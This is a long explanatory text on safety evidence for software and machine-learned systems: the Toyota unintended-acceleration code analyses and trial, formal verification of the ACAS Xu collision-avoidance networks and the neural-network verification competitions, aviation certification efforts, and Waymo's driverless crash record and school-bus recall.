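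NASA's engineers used three static analysis tools and the model checker Spin, which NASA had also used on spacecraft. They also built working models of the throttle functions and compared them with real parts and cars. The software appendix, NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, reports that one tool gave 418 warnings, or 0.74 per thousand lines, counting comments and blank lines. NASA considered a figure near or below one a sign of well-managed development. Another tool flagged 962 places where the program might write past the end of its allotted memory. The engineers reviewed the warnings and found none that led to unintended acceleration.

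Other features made the code hard to analyse. Every task running on the processor could change any of about 9,000 variables, so checking that one variable was safe could require inspecting every task. Two hundred functions were longer than 75 lines, and the longest had 740. Toyota had no set-up for testing the whole program at once, so NASA could not generate large numbers of tests automatically.

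The engineers also worried about the stack, the memory in which a program keeps track of functions it has not finished. If the stack overflows, it can overwrite other data. Toyota's tool calculated that the program needed at most 1,688 of the 4,096 bytes available, but it could not handle recursion. Recursion occurs when a function calls itself, directly or through other functions. Toyota reviewed the recursion by hand and concluded that it could happen only once on any path. NASA traced one path and found that it happened twice, but did not analyse other recursive code. Toyota also argued that an overflow would probably have made the computer restart, and that no such restart had occurred in testing.

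NASA was looking for a fault that would open the throttle with the pedal released, keep the engine running normally and leave no error code. With the tools it used, it found no "software defects that unilaterally cause" unintended acceleration. It also did not find the electronics to be "a likely cause of large throttle openings". But it added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur", and that no reasonable amount of testing or analysis could prove such a complex system free of errors.

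Ray LaHood, the US transportation secretary, left out these limits. IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* quotes him as saying there was "no electronic-based cause" for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas, "Period."

### A second reading

In 2007 Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry crashed in Oklahoma, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. When the case, *Bookout v. Toyota*, came to trial in 2013, the plaintiffs' main software witness was Michael Barr, an engineer whose team had spent about 18 months examining Toyota's code in a secure room. In his trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, Barr claimed that NASA had relied on wrong information about several safeguards.

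| | NASA | Barr's team |
|---|---|---|
| Time with the code | 4 months | About 18 months |
| Largest use of the stack, before recursion | 41 per cent, from Toyota | 94 per cent |
| Main memory corrects flipped bits | Yes, from Toyota | No |
| Second copies protect critical variables | Yes | Not the throttle command or the operating system's own data |
| Code of the separate monitor chip | Not provided | Read |

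According to Barr, Toyota's estimate of stack use left out about 350 functions and the memory the operating system uses when it switches between tasks. He also counted more than 80,000 violations of MISRA-C, the motor industry's rules for writing safe code in the C language. By a standard measure, 67 functions were too complex to test properly. Toyota had no system for tracking bugs, and it had never reviewed the monitor chip's code because the supplier had not provided it.

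The coding-rule violations are the weakest part of this evidence. Many of the rules concern clarity, and breaking one does not necessarily create a fault. The missing protection for the throttle command matters far more, because without it the program could not tell a corrupted command from a driver pressing the pedal.

Philip Koopman, who also testified for the plaintiffs, criticised the overall design. In the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013), he explains that a safe design needs two independent computers that check each other, each with its own inputs. Toyota's two chips shared the converter that turned sensor voltages into numbers, and many of the safety checks ran on the processor they were supposed to check. Koopman thought a processor could not be trusted to detect its own errors.

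Koopman also described a 2007 Toyota document with several kinds of software inspection marked "no knowledge at Toyota". The supplier Denso had done the detailed design, and Koopman said Toyota could neither check Denso's code nor produce an independent audit of it. Toyota's own reviews were informal and covered only some modules.

### When one task stops

The processor ran 24 tasks. One of them, which the court called "Task X" to protect Toyota's secrets, read the accelerator pedal and calculated the throttle command. A separate task drove the motor. If Task X stopped, the motor task would keep applying the last command, whatever the driver did with the accelerator. All five of the main processor's fail-safe modes were also in Task X, so they would stop with it.

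A watchdog timer, which restarts the computer unless the software keeps resetting it, should catch this kind of failure. But Toyota's software reset the timer from a routine that could keep running after most of the tasks had stopped.

The plaintiffs' experts tested this by stopping tasks in real cars. In one test, they stopped Task X with the cruise control set to 68 mph, and the throttle stuck open. The car went above 90 mph, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds. When the experts stopped each of the 24 tasks in turn, the car failed to detect the loss of 15 of them in at least one test.

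Toyota's monitor chip provided another safeguard. If the driver pressed or released the brake after Task X had died, the chip would detect a mismatch between the two processors, close the throttle almost at once and stall the engine about three seconds later. But if the driver was already braking when the task died, even lightly, the chip acted only after they took their foot completely off the brake, which few people would do in a runaway car. Barr argued that the chip could have restarted the main processor whenever the driver was braking and the throttle failed to close, at no extra cost per car.

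These tests are strong evidence of a dangerous gap in the design, but they do not show how often Task X stops on the road, because the experts stopped it themselves. This distinction explains much of the disagreement with NASA, which set aside possible faults unless it could find a way for the data to become corrupted, and could not demonstrate any corruption inside the software. Barr assumed that some corruption was inevitable and asked whether the car would stay safe when it happened. Barr's question seems the better one for a safety-critical design, but finding that the car would not stay safe does not explain a particular crash.

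### Toyota's defence and the verdict

Toyota had welcomed NASA's findings in 2011, and at the trial it blamed the crash on the driver pressing the wrong pedal. One of its engineers, Ishii, accepted in a deposition that all software has bugs and said the issue was whether a bug was "an important material bug". Toyota's software expert pointed to the layers of protection and described the monitor chip's brake check as a deliberate fail-safe.

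Barr admitted that he could not say for certain which defect had caused the crash. Restarting the car erased any trace of a software failure, and NASA had noted that the car kept no record of what its software was doing before an incident. He therefore reasoned by elimination. According to *Embedded Expert* (2013), a press report on his testimony, he said that the skid marks did not fit a driver pressing the wrong pedal, that the floor mat was not involved, and that a dozen inspections had found no mechanical fault. He concluded that a software malfunction was more likely than not.

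The jury agreed, and in October 2013 it awarded three million dollars in compensation and found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard". Toyota settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages. In the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), Barr wrote that his team had found what NASA had looked for. That is true of the path from a dead task to an open throttle, but nobody had shown the software failing this way on its own. Barr's 800-page report also remained confidential, so other engineers could not check most of it.

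A federal court in California was more cautious about a similar crash. *Toyota Attacks Alleged Evidence of Accelerator Software Bug* (Bronstad, 2013) reports that Toyota asked the court to exclude Barr's evidence. In *In re Toyota Motor Corp* (2013), the court excluded testimony about a specific "full-throttle bug" because the experts could have tested it but had not. It also rejected some opinions about the cause of the crash, but allowed a jury to consider whether the design was defective. This distinction seems sensible, because reading code can show that a design lacks a safeguard, but a claim that a particular bug causes a particular effect needs a test.

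Despite years of testing, Toyota had not closed the gap that Barr described. His team learned where to look by reading the code, but it took a test in a car to show how serious the gap was. Toyota could have run the same test if anyone had thought of stopping a task.

### What ISO 26262 requires

NASA recommended that NHTSA consider regulation and look at the controls used for railways, aircraft, military systems and medical devices. US law still does not specify how carmakers must check their software. Many follow ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electronics in cars, either voluntarily or because their customers insist on it. The standard was first published in November 2011, too late to apply to the 2005 Camry, and the Oklahoma judge did not let Koopman use it in his testimony that afternoon.

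Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could keep control. The ratings run from A to D, with D the most demanding. The 2018 edition grades methods for checking software at each level:

| Method | Level A | Level D |
|---|---|---|
| Tests based on the requirements | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
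| Static analysis | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Formal inspection of the code | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Tests with deliberately introduced faults | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| MC/DC, the strictest coverage measure for airliners | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Formal proof | No recommendation | Recommended |

A carmaker may choose other methods if it can justify them. It must also show that a less critical part of the software cannot disrupt a more critical one by corrupting its memory or taking up its processor time. If Toyota had followed this rule in 2005, its engineers would have had to examine the shared variables and the watchdog. For the most dangerous hazards, the standard sets a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ random hardware failures per hour, but it has no equivalent target for software faults. Confidence in the software therefore depends on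 the methods used, as it does under DO-178C.

### Koopman's case against relying on system tests

Koopman thinks that passing road tests does not show that a conventional car's software is safe, any more than passing a driver test does for a self-driving car. A fleet will meet rare events that no test programme lasts long enough to include, and test planners overlook some combinations of events just as programmers do. Stack overflows and timing faults are especially likely to escape testing. He still wants extensive tests, but as part of a safety case that also covers code reviews, the search for single points of failure and how much of the code the tests exercised.

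Toyota's figures support him. According to NASA, drivers typically reported unintended acceleration about once in 1.4 billion miles. Even if software had caused every reported case, 35 million miles of testing would have had only about a one in 40 chance of producing a case. The failure-free test rule would require 4.2 billion miles to rule out a higher rate with 95 per cent confidence.

Barr also argued that there are too many possible tests to run. The 24 tasks could stop in more than 16 million combinations, and testing them all at one a minute would take 32 years. This argument is less persuasive, because the experts exposed the problem by stopping one task at a time, which requires only 24 basic tests. A few tests can reveal a fault that millions of miles of driving cannot, if someone understands the design well enough to choose the right ones.

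The most serious objection to Koopman is the cars' record on the road. NASA found no consistent rise in complaints across Toyota's models when electronic throttles replaced mechanical ones, although complaints did rise with publicity. If the software was as bad as Barr and Koopman believed, one might expect visible harm. The objection also casts doubt on the recommended practices, since nobody has shown how many crashes they prevent.

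The record makes it unlikely that software caused most of the complaints. But it could not reveal a much smaller problem, because drivers report incidents voluntarily and the car kept no evidence that would distinguish a dead task from a foot on the wrong pedal. The record also became available only after millions of people had driven the cars, so Toyota could not have used it to decide whether the software was safe enough to sell.

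## A collision-avoidance neural network analysed mathematically

The experts who read Toyota's throttle code could work out what would happen if one task stopped. A neural network has no comparable text, because what it has learned is in its weights. Researchers can still analyse some networks mathematically. They have closely studied a neural-network prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft.

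ACAS Xu advises a drone to carry on ("clear of conflict") or to turn left or right, weakly or strongly. Its designers originally stored the advice for each situation in a lookup table. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the table needs more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which is a concern on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes.

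Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time left before the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice, and the drone follows the one with the lowest score.

### Reading the weights and running every line

Each ACAS Xu network contains 300 rectified linear units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative.

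A hypothetical network with two of these units shows why reading a network helps so little. Suppose another aircraft is close by and within 30 degrees of straight ahead, so the drone must turn. It turns if the network's score is at least 12.

```
def turn_score(bearing):         # degrees, negative to the left
    a = max(0, bearing + 10)     # first unit
    b = max(0, 5 - bearing)      # second unit
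    return a + b
```

When the other aircraft is almost straight ahead, both units are positive, the bearing cancels out, and the score is 10 + 5, or 15. If training had produced a 6 instead of the 10, the score would be 11 and the drone would fly on. The 6 is not wrong in itself, though, since a network with a 6 and a 9 would also score 15. No single number implements the requirement to turn, so an engineer has nothing to link that requirement to in the kind of trace required for airliner software. A reviewer can still see how the numbers combine in a network with two units, but each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 such numbers.

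Structural coverage doesn't help either, because testing this program with any one bearing executes every line. The real networks also do the same arithmetic for every input, so one simulated encounter executes all of their code.

In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed a substitute called neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test activates by raising their output above a chosen threshold. Two tests can achieve full neuron coverage of the faulty network with the 6 and still miss the fault. An aircraft 20 degrees to the left activates the second unit and scores 25, and one 20 degrees to the right activates the first unit and scores 26. Both tests pass, yet the drone would fly on towards any aircraft between 7 degrees left and 6 degrees right.

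Experiments on larger networks also cast doubt on the measure. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li, Ma and colleagues found no strong correlation between how much coverage a set of natural inputs achieved and how many of them the network got wrong. For *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated tests designed to raise coverage. Those tests exposed fewer defects, looked less natural and were more biased towards particular answers.

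### A proof with two units

A rectified linear unit is easy to analyse because it has only two states. It outputs a weighted sum of its inputs when it is on and zero when it is off. Once an analyst fixes the state of every unit, the whole network becomes one linear formula, whose lowest value over a range lies at an end of that range. The original two-unit network, with the 10 and the 5, has four cases.

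| First unit | Second unit | Bearings | Score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | On | −30 to −10 | 5 − bearing | 15 |
| On | On | −10 to 5 | 15 | 15 |
| On | Off | 5 to 30 | bearing + 10 | 15 |
| Off | Off | None | – | – |

The score never falls below 15, so the drone turns for every bearing in the range, including the infinitely many that nobody could test. The same method applied to the faulty network gives 11 in the second row and the bearings at which that value occurs.

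The number of cases doubles with each additional unit. Three hundred units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of states, so a tool has to avoid examining most of them.

Even the two-unit proof can be shortened by splitting only on whether the first unit is on or off. If the first unit is off, the bearing is −10 or less, so the second unit alone gives at least 15. If the first unit is on, it gives the bearing plus 10. The second unit gives at least 5 minus the bearing, whichever state it is in, so the total is at least 15.

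### Reluplex and the ten properties

Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' tool, looks for such shortcuts automatically. It turns a property into a search for a counterexample, such as a bearing between −30 and 30 with a score below 12. It uses the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities, but temporarily allows a unit's output not to match its input. When it finds a mismatch, it adjusts either the input or the output, which may upset other parts of the solution, and continues. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only after adjusting the same unit five times.

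Reluplex narrows the range of values that each unit can take as it runs. A unit whose input must be positive is on, so it needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest. The search ends either with a real counterexample or with a contradiction in every branch, which proves the property. The search could still take impractically long in the worst case, because the problem is NP-complete and nobody knows a method that solves such problems quickly in every case.

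"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" compares Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about ACAS Xu, with a limit of four hours per question. The best of the five answered three, while Reluplex answered all eight, each in 93 seconds or less. The paper then checks ten properties that the networks ought to have.

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Hours |
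|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" is never the worst advice | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | Proved | 8 |
| 4. Intruder close ahead, moving away more slowly than the drone: never "clear" | 42 | Proved | 3 |
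| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 |
| 9. Intruder near after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away, in a different network: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 6 |

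The checks that finished took about ten days of computing. Property 2 failed, but the engineers decided that it was too strict and that the networks were acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may not recommend "clear" even when the intruder is far away. For property 8, Reluplex found a situation in which the network's advice differed from the lookup table's, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

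However, simulations had already exposed the same disagreement, so finding it did not require mathematical analysis. The proofs were the more important result. Developers had previously tested the collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If the networks passed that many realistic, independent encounters, the failure-free test rule would support a claim of fewer than one failure in 500,000 encounters. The proof of property 3 rules out failures altogether, but only when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within about three and a half degrees of straight ahead, and both aircraft are flying very fast.

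The ten properties together also do not prove that drones following the advice will avoid collisions. Proving that would require analysing the network together with the movements of both aircraft, because each turn changes the network's next inputs. Tools for this combined analysis now exist. One, CORA, can check whether a network controlling a car keeps a safe distance over a period of time.

### What the tools could handle by 2026

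Researchers now compare their tools in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams worked on 25 sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe 13 tools and 30 sets in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, either proved the property or found a counterexample for 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

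ACAS Xu has become one of the easier tests. The competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, as did later work with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. One check for each of the other six properties brings the total to 186. Three tools completed every check within the limit of 116 seconds each, including property 7, which Reluplex had been unable to complete. Reluplex had taken an average of 2.7 hours per network on property 1, while PyRAT took less than three seconds on each of the 45 checks that appear to correspond to it.

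Results on other kinds of network were more mixed. The table gives the best score by any tool.

| Network | Weights | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| A smaller image classifier with 200 categories | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 39 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
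| Traffic-sign readers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |

Size is evidently not the only obstacle, since α,β-CROWN settled every problem on the largest network. The range of inputs also matters, because a small change to one image leaves many units firmly on or off, whereas property 7 covers nearly every position an intruder could occupy.

Two of the three traffic-sign readers identified more than 95 per cent of German signs correctly in ordinary tests. Yet the analysis proved none of the 45 properties, and in 36 cases it found a limited change to the image that altered the answer. A camera might never produce such changes, so these counterexamples do not give a failure rate.

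Transformers, the type of network used in language models, remain difficult to verify. Those in the competition have only two or three layers and classify about 60 per cent of images correctly. ACT's perfect score in the table needs some caution, because the tool gave ten wrong answers on other problems, three of them about ACAS Xu, and the next-best tool proved only 123 of the 200. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer problems, had left out nearly all those with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed.

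### Properties that nobody can write down

ACAS Xu suits this kind of analysis because its inputs are physical quantities, so a condition such as "the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away" is already a mathematical statement. Nobody has a formula for which pixel patterns show a pedestrian, which is why engineers train networks to recognise pedestrians in images.

Most work on images therefore checks robustness instead. The analyst takes one correctly classified image and checks whether any small change to the pixels could alter the answer. In the competition's transformer problems, each colour value could change by one step on a scale of 255. Another set of problems lets an indoor robot's camera move, but by distances as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof of this kind covers an enormous number of images that all look the same to a person, but if the original image shows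 a pedestrian, the proof does not cover images of that pedestrian half a metre further left, in the rain or behind a parked car.

One way around this is to use a second network that generates images. In one set of 21 problems, the generator takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and produces a picture of a car at that distance. Another network then estimates the distance from the picture. The tool analyses the two as one network with only five inputs, and can check whether the estimate stays close to the true distance. Two tools settled 20 of the problems, proving eight properties and disproving 12. However, such a proof applies only to pictures the generator can produce, and somebody has to judge how well these represent real roads.

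### Rounding errors and faulty proof tools

A proof about a network usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. The lowest score of the original two-unit network is exactly 15. If the requirement had been a score of at least 15, the proof would succeed, but a computer that rounded a result to 14.999999 would not turn the drone.

The tools also round their own calculations. Reluplex measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one in a million, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct answer. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a tiny amount, so in principle one tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both would be marked correct. Under the 2026 rules, such a counterexample no longer overturns a proof. Ladner and colleagues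 admit that the result can still depend on which software runs the network.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing methods for verifying neural networks cannot show that the software itself is free of faults. It instead analyses the C code that carries out a network's calculations, including the rounding. Its 912 test problems involve networks with up to 170,000 weights, far fewer than VGG-16 has.

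Proof tools can also have ordinary bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and one newcomer did so 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug. The organisers include problems with known answers to catch such mistakes, so trust in these proofs depends partly on testing, as it does at Airbus. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

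### How regulators propose to approve learned components

Aviation's existing standards leave no obvious way to approve a neural network. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a review by the engineering standards body SAE International, was written to explain why regulators could not reliably apply those standards to AI. To get a model approved, engineers have to show that its answers are accurate, establish the conditions in which it becomes unreliable, and show that these limits do not create an unacceptable danger, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*.

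EASA, the European regulator, calls its approach "learning assurance", which extends the checks on a program to the data and training that produced it. In a 2026 discussion paper, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely throughout its declared operational domain, meaning the conditions in which its makers say it can be used. Developers must control how they collect, select and label their data, and show that the data represent those conditions. They must also define requirements, test robustness, track versions and monitor the system in service.

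For ACAS Xu, much of this would be fairly easy, because the lookup table provides reference answers. The developers of a pedestrian detector would have to rely much more on their choice of images. The National Research Council's objection to trusting a process applies here too, because good data make a good network more likely but do not show that a particular network is safe.

Formal analysis may supply some of the missing evidence. EASA studied the use of formal analysis in learning assurance with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, which also contributed problems to the competition. The company's networks estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. One property requires the estimate to stay within an expected range when the sensor readings are within given limits, and another requires it to move in the right direction as the readings change. Seven tools settled all 62 problems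 in 2026. The requirements are realistic and engineers can write them down, although a wrong maintenance estimate is less immediately dangerous than a turn towards another aircraft.

The approval system is still unfinished. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* commits the agency to writing rules on trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. The latest version of EASA's technical guidance, released for comment, extends to advanced automation that may operate without a person present. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that by September 2026 EASA still had to respond to comments on its first proposal for rules and had not yet published a second.

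The industry is writing its own standard, known as both ARP6983 and ED-324, to guide the development and approval of aircraft systems that use machine learning. A joint committee of SAE and the European aviation standards body EUROCAE began the work in 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. The committee's slides from that time, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that June, still listed the standard as under development. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG 114*, also lists a planned study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The study's target date is June 2027.

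## Waymo's driverless cars: safety judged from miles driven

No proof like those for ACAS Xu can show that a driverless car will stop for every pedestrian, but people can count its crashes. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs about 4,000 driverless taxis in more than ten American cities and publishes a count of their crashes. Among machine-learned systems that could kill someone, Waymo's cars come closest to being judged on their safety record.

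### Miles needed for a claim about deaths

In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016), researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They started from the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the failure-free test rule, showing a lower rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

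A modest improvement takes far longer to show. Suppose a car is 20 per cent safer than human drivers. Over 11 billion miles, people would cause about 120 deaths on average and the car about 96. Because chance alone typically moves the car's count by about ten either way, testers would need that many miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing the improvement at 95 per cent confidence. The hundred cars would take 500 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

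Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and airbags will still keep most crashes from becoming fatal. He read from RAND's graph that about a million miles would be enough, which 100 cars would cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. This works only if the ratio of deaths to crashes stays roughly the same. A car that avoided most minor crashes but occasionally made a fatal mistake would look safe by Bishop's measure.

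A researcher who had reworked the problem with colleagues gave another reply in the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Developers of such cars take many precautions, so the driving should be judged by how much it adds to the confidence they already have. The researcher still found strong claims hard to prove, because confidence after a safe record depends heavily on confidence before it. Engineers face the same difficulty when they combine tests with a prior belief about a shutdown program.

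### What Waymo knew before the drivers left

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. That month it published its record of about 6.1 million miles there, nearly all with a trained driver at the wheel. Human drivers in Phoenix have about 0.10 serious-injury crashes per million miles, or fewer than one on average over that distance, so even a record with no such crashes would have been weak evidence that Waymo's cars were safer. Showing that with 95 per cent confidence takes about 30 million miles without a serious-injury crash. The trained drivers also took over when they saw trouble, so Waymo had to simulate what the car would have done without them.

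Most of the confidence therefore had to come from Waymo's tests in simulation and on closed courses. In one study, its engineers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, and put the software in the place of each driver. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had created the danger, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The engineers also compare the software with a model of a sober driver who is watching the danger, a harder standard than the average motorist.

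Waymo checks the results for each new version against its own approval criteria. It also maintains a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. After release, it uses its crash record to check whether that judgement was sound. Waymo has the best driving record of any learned system, but it says explicitly that its crash record is not meant to settle whether the system is safe enough. Outsiders can download the data behind the crash record, but they largely have to trust the company about the evidence in its safety case.

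### The comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. To estimate how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance, the company uses police records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice. Counting it once would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

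Waymo makes two important adjustments to the human crash rate. People fail to report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. It also weights each part of a city by how much its cars drive there, since people crash more often in crowded districts than in quiet ones.

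| Worst result of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The ranges allow only for chance in Waymo's crashes and treat the human rate as exact, so the real uncertainty is wider, especially for the first row. The last row depends on three crashes, and Waymo leaves out a crash if it cannot get the police report in time. Three missing crashes would double the count, but the reduction would still be about 90 per cent.

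The comparison does not adjust for time of day. It also compares new cars full of sensors with all other traffic, including old cars and drunk drivers, and critics say that this mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested that objection using insurance claims from 25.3 million miles of driving. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 per cent fewer than people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance, so better cars evidently explain very little of the difference.

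The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an outside body funded by American car insurers, has also studied 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* adds that the cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, almost exactly Waymo's own figure, but that in Austin they crashed 4 per cent more often than people did. Waymo's later figures for Austin show 84 per cent fewer crashes, but count only those that hurt somebody.

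All this is good evidence that the cars injure far fewer people per mile on city streets.

### Whether the record covers deaths

Waymo must have passed Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles within days of the end of June 2026, but that distance is enough to show that its cars are less deadly than human drivers only if nobody dies. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was killed by another car, whose driver fled, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The Waymo may well not have been at fault, but the national average also includes deaths in crashes involving blameless drivers, so a fair count has to include this one. With one death, supporting the same claim takes about 435 million miles.

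The average of 1.09 is also the wrong comparison for taxis on city streets, since it includes fast rural roads. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to make a separate claim about deaths. The "serious injury or death" category includes deaths, but serious injuries are much more common and could hide a different trend in deaths.

### The school buses

American drivers have to stop when a school bus is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on after stopping for such buses, while the lights were still flashing.

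NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The software already had a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do next. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off. The combination could be dangerous even if the old feature and the new predictions each generally worked correctly.

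Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then passed a stopped school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Also in October, Waymo's engineers looked into a rise in such events and found the cause. Between 5 and 17 November they updated all 3,067 vehicles so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over getting out of the way. In December the company declared a recall. Police had issued 12 citations for the behaviour, and there had been no collisions.

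The crash comparison could not have revealed any of this, because passing a bus without hitting anyone is not a crash. Testing the August release in a simulated long wait behind a school bus might have revealed it, and so might reviewing which rules could override the duty to stay stopped.

It is still unclear whether the fix worked. In a letter of 20 November, the Austin school district reported five incidents that month after Waymo's updates. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) quotes the district's lawyer as saying that one car passed a school bus while a student "was still in the road". The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and the company refused. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into the fix because most of the incidents reported to it happened after the update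 was complete.

At least one of these later incidents had another cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigator, describes a car in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on 12 January. The car sent a human assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The update may therefore have fixed the fault Waymo found without giving parents the car they wanted, one that never passes a stopped school bus.

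The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Waymo told Reuters it had received no citations since March 2026. Waymo also says its cars behave better around school buses than people do. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the company's safety chief pointed to more than 10,000 human violations a year in Austin. Waymo had about two dozen at the time. But Austin has vastly more human drivers than Waymos, so the totals mean little without the number of school buses each group encountered.

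### New software and new roads

The August release shows why miles driven with old software may be poor evidence about new software. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, and here an improvement to the predictions caused dangerous behavior within weeks.

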